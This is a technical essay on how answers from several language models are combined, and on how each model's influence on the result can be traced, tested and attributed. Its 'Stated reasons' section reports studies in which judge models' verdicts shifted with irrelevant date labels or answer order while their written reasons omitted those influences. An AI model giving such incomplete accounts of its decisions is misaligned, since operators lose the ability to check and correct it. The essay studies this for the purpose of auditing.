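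Running the final model without the members only partly reveals their influence, because its output varies from run to run. Suppose it returns 5 in 70% of runs alone and in 95% of runs when it has the members' answers. Together, those answers raise the chance of a 5 by 25 percentage points. But when a particular run returns 5, nobody can tell whether it would have done so without them. The comparison measures influence across many runs, and an operator usually has the record of only one.

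The decision is even harder to trace when the final model is also a member. In the "Smooth" example from Wang and colleagues, the final model may have chosen its own earlier wording over the other five answers, or it may have written similar sentences again because the same model was answering the same question.

### The order of the answers

The final model's prompt has to present the members' answers in some order, and that order can change the result, whereas the order of five ratings doesn't affect their median.

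In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) measured this with recent models. They took descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw. Adding the flaw typically changed about 2% of the text. They showed each model all 1,858 pairs in both orders and asked it to choose the sounder version. The per-order score is the share of correct choices over all presentations. The both-orders score is the share of pairs for which the model chose correctly in both orders.

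Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 66% per order but only 43% in both orders. The gap reveals how often its choice depended on the order. A pair that the model gets right in only one order adds half a point to the first score and nothing to the second, so the share of such pairs is

2 × (66% − 43%) = 46%

Reversing the order therefore changed the model's choice on nearly half of the pairs. The strongest models in the test, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored 86–88% in each order, and 78–79% when a pair counted only if they were right in both orders. These scores imply that reversing the order changed their choice on roughly one pair in six.

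These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary use, because the researchers had removed the pairs that some models solved easily in both orders. They also ran each presentation only once, so part of the variation is chance. Chance doesn't explain all of it, though, because the models that were right in only one order were usually right when the sound version came first.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of answer order in a stacked ensemble. They chose five members with clearly different accuracies, gave their answers to one final model, and varied the order of the answers and whether the prompt stated each member's accuracy.

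| Order of the answers | Competition mathematics | Causal reasoning | Expert knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate member first | 52.4% | 80.6% | 40.6% |
| Most accurate member first | 50.0% | 79.2% | 38.5% |
| Random | 49.8% | 79.8% | 40.1% |
| Random, with each member's accuracy stated | 53.8% | 77.4% | 44.8% |

Accuracy was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher when the best members came last than when they came first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the final model gives more weight to what it read most recently. This small difference can hide a larger number of changed answers, because answers that become right offset answers that become wrong. Stating the members' accuracies had a larger effect, and it lowered accuracy on causal reasoning. A sentence about a member's past record can therefore change the final decision even when all five members' answers stay the same.

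The position with the advantage differed between the two studies. In the comparison of experiments, the sound version did better when it came first, whereas the ensemble did better when its strongest answers came last. An operator therefore can't correct for order with one general rule, and would have to test the particular final model and task.

Running the final model again doesn't reveal whether it favors candidates in certain positions if their order stays fixed. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for solving visual puzzles in which a judging model reads candidate solutions in three separate runs, and lists as a known limitation that the candidates appear in the same order each time. Three matching verdicts could then reflect the same preference for a position.

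Order may matter less when the final model summarises many texts instead of choosing between a few. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined how well GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B represented individual comments when summarising 500 or 1,000 public comments. Representation did not consistently improve or worsen further down the list. The analysis averaged over groups of twenty positions, however, so it could not have detected an advantage limited to the first or last few comments.

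Chance also affects the final model's decision. Zhang and colleagues ran the final model ten times on every test question and averaged the results, because single runs varied too much to compare ensembles. A user who receives only one answer cannot average out this variation.

### Thirty-six routes through two layers

Each extra layer multiplies the possible paths from the members to the result. An ensemble of six members with a single combining step has six paths. In the default Mixture-of-Agents design, each of the six first-layer answers can reach the final model through any of the six second-layer answers, so there are 36 paths. Another layer of six would bring the number to 216.

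The number of routes is an upper limit, since a second-layer model may ignore most of what it receives. The more serious problem is that an answer's origin can be lost between layers. Suppose one first-layer answer contains a wrong date and three second-layer models copy it. The final model then receives the date in three of its six answers and may treat this as independent agreement. Without the first-layer answers, it can't tell that all three copies come from one source.

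An outsider who has stored all twelve intermediate answers could find this error by searching for the date. Searching works for names, numbers and unusual phrases, but it works poorly for a judgement, such as whether a company's results are encouraging, because several models can word the same judgement differently or reach it independently.

Experiments also require more model runs. To test the effect of removing one first-layer answer, an operator has to rerun all six second-layer models and the final model, seven runs in total. Removing a second-layer answer requires only one new run. In both cases, the operator has to repeat the runs to separate the effect of the removal from chance.

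### Stated reasons

Xing prompts the final model only for a label. An operator could easily request a reason as well, but that explanation would be more generated text and might omit what actually changed the decision.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six models by adding irrelevant labels to pairs of answers. They labeled one answer as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. They ran the models at temperature zero, so random variation is unlikely to explain large differences. The models had to give a short reason for each verdict.

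On 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, swapping the dates attached to the two answers changed how often GPT-4o chose the first one by 30 percentage points. For Llama 3 70B, the change was 37 points. On pairs of creative texts, the change for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points. None of the reasons the three models gave mentioned the dates.

On factual questions, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B mentioned the dates more often, in 46% and 57% of their reasons respectively, but both models' verdicts still shifted by more than 30 points. On creative texts, they mentioned the dates in 0% and 5% of their reasons, and their verdicts still shifted by about 30 points. Whether a model discloses an influence thus depends on the task as well as the model. *The Silent Judge* (2025), which describes the same kind of test, reports that the models instead justified their verdicts by qualities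 such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

These models are now outdated, and the labels were artificial, but experiments by Ebadian and colleagues provide more recent evidence. In one example, a model judged two versions of an experiment, a sound one and a flawed one that left failed cases out of its calculation. When the sound version came first, the model wrote that leaving them out "raises a red flag". When the sound version came second, it praised the same choice as a good way to isolate the effect under study. Either explanation would look reasonable to a reader who saw only that one. The researchers selected this example and give no figure for how often such reversals occur.

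Their other results show that a reason can be accurate but incomplete. When a model chose correctly in only one of the two orders, a second model checked whether the explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6's explanations did so in 92% of cases, so the model was not just picking the first option and inventing a justification. But the flaw alone can't explain the choice, because the model chose the flawed version when the order was reversed. The order also affected the choice, and a reader with only the explanation could not know this.

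The same doubt would apply if a final model reported, "I followed the rhetoric member because the headline emphasises the fall." The report could be true, but to check it, an operator would have to remove or alter the rhetoric member's reply and run the final model again.

### What the stored answers are good for

Wang and colleagues defend their design by citing its readable intermediate answers, which do have some value. Xing likewise says the financial system gives useful explanations. In Case 4, the rhetoric member explains that CIS stands for collective investment scheme and that Sebi, the Indian regulator, oversees such schemes. Unlike a single run that returns only "negative", this gives a reader something to check. Someone who knows Indian securities law can verify the explanation and judge whether it is really bad news for the company if a scheme falls outside the category.

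Niimi's median, by comparison, does not show why any member chose its rating. Five members could give the same rating because they all misunderstood the review in the same way, and an outsider who recomputed the median would not notice.

However, the readable texts come from the members, not the final model. An operator could have seven members write full analyses, reduce each one to a label, take a majority vote, and keep the analyses for later inspection. Xing tested a version of this with the same seven instructions and a vote in place of the final model. It was usually less accurate, but its answers were readable and anyone could repeat the combining step. The texts are therefore a good reason to let members write out their reasoning, but they don't make up for the traceability lost by replacing the vote with a model.

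Niimi's objection holds on that narrower point. A final model adds a step that nobody can recompute from the stored answers, and experiments with judging models give reason to expect the wording and order of the answers, and the model's own view, to affect that step. An operator who can rerun the final model can still estimate a member's influence by removing that member's answer and observing how often the result changes.

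## Measuring how much each member influenced the result

Each member's influence can be measured using v(S), the chance that the final model repeats its original result when its prompt contains only the answers of the members in the set S. The members' total influence is v(N) − v(∅), where N is the full set of members and ∅ is the empty set. In the earlier example, where the members' answers raised the chance of a 5 from 70% to 95%, the total is 0.25. Dividing that total among the members is harder.

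The simplest way to estimate v(S) is to run the final model, say, 20 times and count how often it returns the result. An operator with access to the model's token probabilities can sometimes calculate the chance instead. *ContextCite* (2024), a method for tracing a response to parts of the prompt, multiplies the probabilities of the response's tokens to get the probability of the whole response. This avoids sampling noise when the final model returns only a label. If the model first writes out its reasoning, the label's probability depends on that reasoning, so the operator still needs repeated runs.

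### Comparing the texts

The method that takes the least computation compares each member's answer with the result and ranks the members by similarity, with no further model runs. In Mixture-of-Agents, Wang and colleagues measured similarity with BLEU, a standard score based on shared word sequences. The answers that the evaluator preferred also tended to be closer to the result by TF-IDF, which compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight, and by Levenshtein similarity, which is based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other.

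These correlations connect similarity with quality, not with influence. Similarity can credit members for points that the final model would have made anyway. It can also miss influence, because a member that points out an error in the other answers may change the result completely while sharing few words with it. Similarity is even less useful for labels. In Xing's Case 2, the headline about Barclays, only the rhetoric member's label matched the final "negative", so judging by similarity would give that member all the credit, although six of the seven replies mentioned the fall in Barclays' shares.

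To improve the comparison, the operator can have the final model answer several times without seeing the members' answers. Phrases that appear in both a member's answer and the result, but never in these unaided answers, are better evidence of copying, although several members may have supplied the same phrase.

### Removing one member

A removal test leaves out one member's answer and reruns the final model. The influence of member i is then

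v(N) − v(N without i)

When the ensemble has one combining step, only the final model has to run again. For seven members, the operator tests the full set and seven sets that each leave out one member. Running each of these eight sets 20 times takes 160 calls to the final model.

Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of the result is about one half, the share observed in 20 runs is typically off by 11 percentage points, and the difference between two such shares by 16. A member must therefore change the chance by about 30 points before the test can reliably detect it. Reducing the margin of error to 10 points takes about 200 repeats of each set, or 1,600 calls.

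Repeating the test more times doesn't help when members duplicate each other. Suppose that members A and B give the same answer and member C's answer is irrelevant. The observed result has a probability of 0.2 when the prompt contains neither A's nor B's answer, and 0.8 when it contains at least one of them. Removing only A or only B leaves the probability at 0.8 because the other's answer is still there, and removing C has no effect. The test therefore gives all three members an influence of zero, although A and B together raised the probability by 0.6. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes the same failure, in which single removals underestimate two agents that supply equivalent critical information. Ensembles are especially prone to this problem because their members all answer the same question and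 often agree.

### Changing or reordering the answers

Removing an answer also shortens the prompt and moves the later answers up, and either change could affect the result. An operator can avoid this by instead replacing the answer with one that has the opposite label, or one that keeps the label but drops the reasons. For Case 2, the operator could keep the rhetoric member's "negative" but delete its remark that the headline emphasises Barclays' fall. If the final model then stopped returning "negative", the remark mattered more than the label. Testing one replacement for each of seven members takes 160 calls, the same as single removals.

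Replacing an agent's output can reveal influence that removing the agent does not. Jiang and colleagues removed agents from four kinds of workflow, including meeting summaries and medical advice, and also inserted false statements of varying severity into the agents' outputs. Some agents contributed little content but could make the whole system fail when their output was corrupted. An agent's normal contribution is therefore separate from the damage it can do, and an operator may need to know both.

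Reordering the answers shows how much an answer's position matters. Seven answers can appear in 5,040 orders, too many to test, but the operator can shuffle them before each of the 20 repeats without adding runs. The average then reflects the member's influence across many positions.

To test the effect of position, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 160 options, only one of which was correct, and moved the correct option through the list (*Overwhelmed by Choice*). The later it appeared, the less likely Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, was to choose it. With 160 options, combining the choices from several shuffled orders raised accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points. The preference for early options grew as the list got longer, so it may be much weaker with seven answers.

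The same experiments show that raw attention weights are a poor measure of influence. Language models compute these weights internally to control how much each earlier token contributes to the next step, and an operator of an open model could read them without any reruns. With 80 options, Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini gave more to the later options, yet both mostly chose early ones. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method that learns to turn attention into influence scores, and also applies it to the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

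### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the participants. Applying it to an ensemble means adding the members' answers to the prompt one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much each addition changes the chance of the result. A member's Shapley value is its average change over all orders. "Order" here refers to when members are added, not where their answers appear in the prompt.

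For members A, B and C, there are six orders:

| Order of joining | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Whichever of A and B joins first raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.8, and the other then adds nothing. Each joins before the other in half of the orders, so each receives 0.3, and C receives zero.

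The general formula groups together the orders in which the same members have already joined. For n members, the value of member i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For A, the empty set has a weight of 1/3 and the set containing only C has a weight of 1/6. A adds 0.6 in both cases and nothing to any set that contains B, so its value is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.3.

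Shapley values always add up to the total influence, here 0.6. They give equal shares to members with the same effect and zero to a member that never changes anything. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) notes that an agent that lowers a system's performance can have a negative value. In a stacked ensemble, a negative value means the member made the observed result less likely.

However, the equal split between A and B is a convention. Perhaps the final model relied only on A's wording in the run that produced the result, and would have used B only if A had been missing. The values would still be 0.3 each, because they too describe many runs rather than a particular one.

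The cost grows quickly, because every additional member doubles the number of sets. With 20 repeats, seven members require the following numbers of calls:

| Method | Sets tested | Calls to the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Textual similarity | None | 0 |
| Single removals | 8 | 160 |
| Single removals and removals of pairs | 29 | 580 |
| Shapley values from all subsets | 128 | 2,560 |

Removing members in pairs is a useful compromise. It would reveal the influence of A and B, since the chance falls to 0.2 when both are missing, but it would miss the influence of three members that all gave the same answer.

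Jiang and colleagues compared methods that need less computation with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions. Three agents each handled a separate part of a question, and v was the score of their combined answer on a checklist. A rank correlation of 1 means a method ranked the agents in the same order as the exact values.

| Method | Rank correlation with exact values | Average model calls per question |
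|---|---|---|
| Exact values from all subsets | 1.000 | 95.9 |
| Single removals | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| A language model estimating the contributions | 0.479 | 13.7 |
| Tracing each scored point back through the record | 0.814 | 13.7 |

The tracing method is their own proposal. A language model starts from each point that earned a score, identifies the earlier statements it came from, and continues back to the agents that introduced them. A formula then divides the credit. The method requires no reruns and did much better than removing one agent at a time, but the test suited it because the agents worked on separate parts and their outputs did not interact. In a stacked ensemble, several members often make the same point, and the final model may have reached it alone. The tracing model would then have to guess the source from the text, a weakness it shares with similarity measures.

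### Xing's removal test

Using GPT-3.5, Xing tested how removing a single member affected the financial ensemble. Each removal started from a five-member version that excluded the two investors. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three sets of messages.

| Change to the five-member ensemble | Financial news (2,264) | Online posts (771) | News headlines (7,906) | Average |
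|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove mood | −0.71 | −0.01 | −0.58 | −0.43 |
| Remove rhetoric | −2.12 | +0.64 | −0.80 | −0.76 |
| Remove speaker | +3.00 | +0.51 | +0.01 | +1.17 |
| Remove topic | +0.04 | +0.25 | −0.66 | −0.12 |
| Remove outside references | +4.32 | −0.01 | −0.52 | +1.26 |
| Use no members | −1.90 | −3.38 | −9.46 | −4.91 |
| Add the two investors | +0.77 | +1.16 | +0.71 | +0.88 |

Removing all five members lowered accuracy by 4.91 points, although the average changes from the five single removals add up to a gain of 1.12 points. If the members contributed independently, the two figures should be about equal. The most likely explanation is that the members overlap, as A and B do, so when one is missing, the other four supply most of what it would have contributed. Xing likewise concludes that the members have "complicated non-linear interactions".

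The individual figures are noisy, so they are much less certain than this overall pattern, and Xing gives no margins of error. If one run of an ensemble was right and another wrong on one message in ten, chance alone would typically move the three-set average by about half a point, which is more than the measured effects of the mood and topic members. The two large positive averages come almost entirely from the financial news. On the headlines, by far the largest set, removing the speaker member made no difference and removing any other member lowered accuracy slightly.

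The sum is even noisier because all five changes share one starting score. If that score were half a point too low, every change would be half a point too high, and the sum would be 2.5 points too high. Correcting for this would turn +1.12 into −1.38, but the loss from using no members would also grow, to 5.41 points. The evidence for interaction would therefore still hold after a fairly large error. However, the score without members comes from an ordinary single run with its own, shorter prompt, so the prompt's wording may explain part of the drop.

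Xing ranks the two investors as most important, then the mood, rhetoric and topic members, and the speaker and outside-references members last. The investors' top ranking is based on an unequal comparison, because Xing added them as a pair but removed the others one at a time. Xing describes the ranking as preliminary and specific to GPT-3.5.

### Average usefulness and influence on one decision

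Xing's test measures how useful a member is on average, not how much it influenced a particular decision. Suppose a member changes 200 of the 2,264 decisions on financial news, correcting 100 and making 100 wrong. Removing it would leave accuracy unchanged, even though it determined the result for 200 messages. Similarly, we can't tell from the rhetoric member's average of 0.76 points whether that member caused the "negative" in Case 2.

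Shapley values measure each member's influence on a decision when v is the chance of the observed result, and each member's average usefulness when v is accuracy over many questions. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) uses accuracy as v for a system in which agents of different sizes propose strategies, vote on them and share a memory. Without the memory, the largest agent had the highest Shapley value at every level of difficulty, even where the system selected other agents more often. How often a system picks an agent's proposal is therefore an unreliable measure of that agent's usefulness.

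Measuring a member's usefulness takes many model calls because each set of members must be tested on many questions. Zhang and colleagues estimated Shapley values for 40 possible members of a stacked ensemble. There are about a trillion subsets of 40 members, so they sampled 40 sets for each member and ran the final model on 20 questions per set, once with the member and once without, which took 64,000 calls. On competition mathematics, the five members with the highest values formed a less accurate ensemble than five chosen by adding members one at a time, a method that took 16,000 calls. One probable reason is that two members with the same strengths can both have high values, even though the second adds little once the first is in the group.

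### Attributing a response to parts of the prompt

The final model receives the members' answers as passages in its prompt, so methods for tracing a response to parts of the prompt apply directly. Researchers developed these methods mainly for models that answer from retrieved documents, where the prompt may contain hundreds of sentences, too many to test every subset.

ContextCite removes random groups of passages, records the probability of the original response each time, and fits a simple formula to the results. As *SelfCite* (2025) explains, the fitting procedure favours formulas in which most passages have a weight of zero. In its simplest form, the formula is

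estimated chance = b + w_1·s_1 + ... + w_k·s_k

where s_i is 1 if passage i is in the prompt and 0 if it is not, b is a constant, and the weight w_i is the passage's influence score. An ordinary fit to all eight subsets of A, B and C gives weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0, the same as the Shapley values. But the formula then predicts a chance of 0.95 when both A and B are present, and the true figure is 0.8. A sum of separate weights can't represent the fact that the second copy adds nothing.

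This also makes such scores harder to evaluate. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two common tests. One removes the passages with the highest scores and measures how far the probability of the response falls. The other checks whether the scores predict the relative effects of different removals. In the example, removing only A has no effect, so the first test would make A's score of 0.3 look wrong unless the tester also removed B.

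Recent work has reduced the number of model calls needed to measure single removals. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026) studies how few calls are enough to approximate the effects of all single removals at once, with a mathematical guarantee that depends on the model's responses being stable. Reducing calls matters more for a prompt with a thousand passages than for an ensemble with seven members. Even exact results would give A and B an effect of zero.

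Another approach is to test whether an answer came from the prompt at all. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a probe, a small program trained to read a model's internal activity, to tell whether an answer was based on the prompt or on what the model learned in training. When the prompt contained only irrelevant passages, the probe attributed 92% of answers to the model's own knowledge. When either source was enough to answer, it attributed 87.1% to the prompt. If final models behave similarly, they may often rely on the members' answers even for facts they already know. However, the probe requires access to the model's internals, and these results do not identify which passage the model used.

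Finding the right passage is harder. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) used three programs to rank earlier steps as possible sources of an agent's action. All three put the same step first in 37.85% of cases, and they were right in 77.16% of those. Agreement among the programs was therefore a useful sign, but it was absent in most cases.

### Finding the agent responsible for a failure

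In related work, researchers start from a wrong result and try to identify which agent caused it. The systems they study are usually more complicated than a stacked ensemble, with agents that search the web, write code and pass work to one another over many steps. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 such systems. They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and they hold the agent that made the earliest decisive error responsible. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

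The researchers then gave the records to language models and asked them to name the responsible agent and step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 220 failures with fuller records, which included the instructions and messages each agent had received. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the 2025 collection.

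| Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 collection, best original results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Fuller records, reduced to the agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |
| Fuller records, complete | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Fuller records, with reruns to check suspects | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 2025 collection, short records, Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| 2025 collection, long records, Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |

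Newer models do considerably better, but on long records even Claude Opus 5 names the wrong step nearly two-thirds of the time. The percentages appear to come from only 63 short records and 28 long ones, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between complete and reduced records is a strong reason to store the final model's exact prompt with the members' answers.

Other methods may work better than asking a large language model to find the failing step. Zhu (2026) reports in *StepFinder* that a lightweight program located the step more accurately than language-model judges and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. Zheng and colleagues found that small open models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. On the short records, Alibaba's Qwen 7B named the right step at most 14% of the time, while a probe reading its internal activity found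 it 48% of the time.

The correct answer in these tests also depends on the convention for assigning blame. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a failure can contain several errors that each meet the definition of decisive. Zhang, Yin and colleagues choose the earliest. Chen, Wang and colleagues instead hold a checking agent responsible if it missed an error it was supposed to catch. An invented fact could therefore count against the agent that invented it in the first collection and against the checker in the second.

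The definition has another gap when members make the same mistake. Suppose that A and B both give the same wrong answer and the final model repeats it. Correcting only A or only B may change nothing, because the other's wrong answer remains. If so, neither member has made a decisive error. Only correcting the final model's step turns the failure into a success, so the final model receives all the blame, even though A and B supplied the wrong answer.

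## Combining answers by a fixed rule

With a fixed rule, measuring a member's influence takes arithmetic instead of model calls. Exact Shapley values for seven members took 2,560 calls to a final model, but with a fixed rule they take only 128 short calculations. For this to work, the rule must specify a result for every set of answers, including ties and the empty set.

### Reading influence off the record

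Besides the majority vote and the median, an operator can use the mean, which adds up the answers and divides the sum by their number, k, or a weighted vote, which gives each member i a stated weight w_i and returns the label s with the largest total

W(s) = sum of w_i over the members that answered s

The majority vote is the special case in which all weights are equal. The table shows the results of three of the rules on five restaurant ratings, before and after one member's rating changes to 5.

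| Ratings from members A to E | Majority vote | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 5, 2, 2, 3, 3 (A changed) | Tie between 2 and 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 3, 5 (E changed) | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |

Every member has the same influence on the mean, since changing one rating by d stars changes the result by d/k. A member's influence on the vote or the median depends on the other members' answers. Member A's rating affected both, but E could have given any rating from 1 to 5 without changing either result.

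For a weighted vote, the outsider compares a member's weight with the margin, which is the winner's lead over the runner-up. Removing one of the winner's supporters changes the result if its weight exceeds the margin, and switching it to the runner-up changes the result if twice its weight does. With ratings of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 and equal weights, the margin is three votes, so no member could have changed the result alone. Removing members one at a time therefore gives each an influence of zero, as it did for duplicate answers under a final model, but with a fixed rule, testing the removal of pairs and larger groups takes only simple arithmetic.

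A majority vote needs a separate rule for ties. Niimi gives the example of two votes for 1, two for 2 and one for 3, where the majority vote has no winner but the median is 2. This is one reason Niimi prefers the median for star ratings. The median only works for labels that have an order, so it can't combine labels such as "sports" and "business". It can also fall between two labels when the ensemble has an even number of members.

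de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, took a majority vote among 11 models from 2025 and broke ties alphabetically. When they classified why scientific papers cite one another, a tie between "background" and "method" therefore always went to "background". That is arbitrary but easy to trace, and it made little difference, because ties occurred in at most 1.44% of cases on any task.

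### Condorcet's result

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. For example, five members might each choose the right one of two labels 70% of the time and make independent errors, meaning that one member's error doesn't change the chance of another's. The majority is right when at least three members are right.

| Members that are right | Probability |
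|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309 |
| Exactly 4 | 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360 |
| All 5 | 0.7⁵ = 0.168 |
| At least 3 | 0.837 |

The factors 10 and 5 count the groups of three and four members that could be right. The majority is right 83.7% of the time, almost 14 percentage points more than any one member. With nine such members the figure would be 90.1%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. Voting lowers accuracy if the members are usually wrong. Five members that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 31.7% of the time.

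### Shared errors

Language models do not make independent errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two members with error rates p_1 and p_2 are both wrong:

P(both wrong) = p_1·p_2 + ρ·√(p_1(1 − p_1)·p_2(1 − p_2))

Here ρ is the correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the members always fail together. If each member is wrong on 30% of questions, both are wrong on 9% of questions when ρ is 0 and on 17% when ρ is 0.39.

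The second value of ρ comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers, dating from 2024 and 2025, judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes carrying the same information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

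Adding more models with this correlation can never raise the effective number of independent models above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas it would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had had the same error rates but been independent.

The next table compares the vote with the best single member on Kohli's three tests and on multiple-choice questions from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

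| Test | Members | Majority vote | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Kohli's figures may exaggerate the problem for ordinary questions. The tests include many items on which people disagree, and the "right" label is whatever most of 100 people chose, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. But the pattern is similar on the law questions, which have more definite answers. When several models got one of these questions wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

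Comparing the vote with the best member also somewhat understates the vote's usefulness, because an operator needs questions with known answers to find out which member is best. On news topics, the 11 models that de-Marcos and colleagues tested scored between 81.4% and 91.3%, and their majority vote scored 87.4%. Someone who picked a model at random would usually have done worse than the vote.

Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues trained small programs to read true-or-false verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of program it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This can happen because a partner from another family may also be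 wrong more often, which the first term of the formula accounts for.

It also isn't always obvious which models are similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection. The paper also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so voting may help less as models improve.

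Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate how far voting could go with unlimited members. In their model, each member has a hidden, normally distributed score on every question and errs when the score falls below a threshold. If r is the correlation between the hidden scores and α each member's accuracy, the error rate of an infinitely large group is

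Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √r )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. On medical questions, they measured an average r of 0.55. At that value, infinitely many members with an accuracy of 70% would still be wrong 24% of the time.

The limit may be lower still. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a vote can't be right when every member is wrong. If that happens on a share β of the questions, no rule that returns one of the members' answers can exceed an accuracy of 1 − β. All 67 models in Chen's test failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a model like the one above predicted 2.1%. That 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On graduate-level science questions without answer options, β was 12.7%.

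An operator cannot calculate this limit from the correlations between pairs of members' errors. Suppose that three members are each wrong half of the time and that no two of them have correlated errors. If either none or exactly two of them are wrong on each question, they never all fail together. If either exactly one or all three are wrong on each question, they all fail together on a quarter of the questions. The operator therefore has to count the joint failures on questions with known answers. In principle, Chen's limit does not apply to a final model that writes its own answer, since that model can be right when every member is wrong.

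### Weights from past accuracy

Equal votes waste information when some members are known to be better than others. Suppose that the right label is positive or negative with equal probability, that the members err independently, and that member i is right with probability p_i whichever label is correct. If it answers "positive", that answer is p_i/(1 − p_i) times as likely when the right label is positive as when it is negative. If it answers "negative", the ratio is the other way round. Independent evidence multiplies, so

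odds of positive = (product of p_i/(1 − p_i) over members answering positive) / (the same product over members answering negative)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The positive label is more likely when its supporters have the larger total of

w_i = log( p_i / (1 − p_i) )

This is a weighted vote, and Turkmen and colleagues prove that under these assumptions no other rule makes fewer errors. A member that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts as evidence for the other label.

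With natural logarithms, a member with 90% accuracy has a weight of log 9, or 2.20, and a member with 60% accuracy has a weight of log 1.5, or 0.41. The weights of five 60% members total 2.03, so if all five answer "positive" and the 90% member answers "negative", the result is "negative". This decision has only a 54% chance of being right, and a sixth 60% member answering "positive" would reverse it. Over many questions, the weighted vote in this group of six is right 90% of the time, because it always follows the strongest member, while an equal vote with ties broken at random is right only 77% of the time.

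The unequal rule is as traceable as the equal one. The record lists a contribution of 2.20 for one member and 0.41 for each of the others, and anyone can add them up. It should also include the practice questions the operator used to estimate the accuracies. A member that answered all 20 practice questions correctly would have an infinite weight. A common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which gives an accuracy of 21 out of 22 and a weight of 3.04.

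Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the formula to K possible labels:

w_i = log( (K − 1)·p_i / (1 − p_i) )

With four labels, a member at 90% has a weight of 3.30 and a member at 60% has a weight of 1.50, so three agreeing members at 60% now outweigh the strong one. Their agreement counts for more because independent members that are wrong would rarely all pick the same one of the three wrong labels. This independence assumption failed badly on the Colombian law questions, where models that were wrong usually chose the same option. If all members are equally accurate, as with repeated runs of one model, the formula gives them equal weights and becomes the majority vote.

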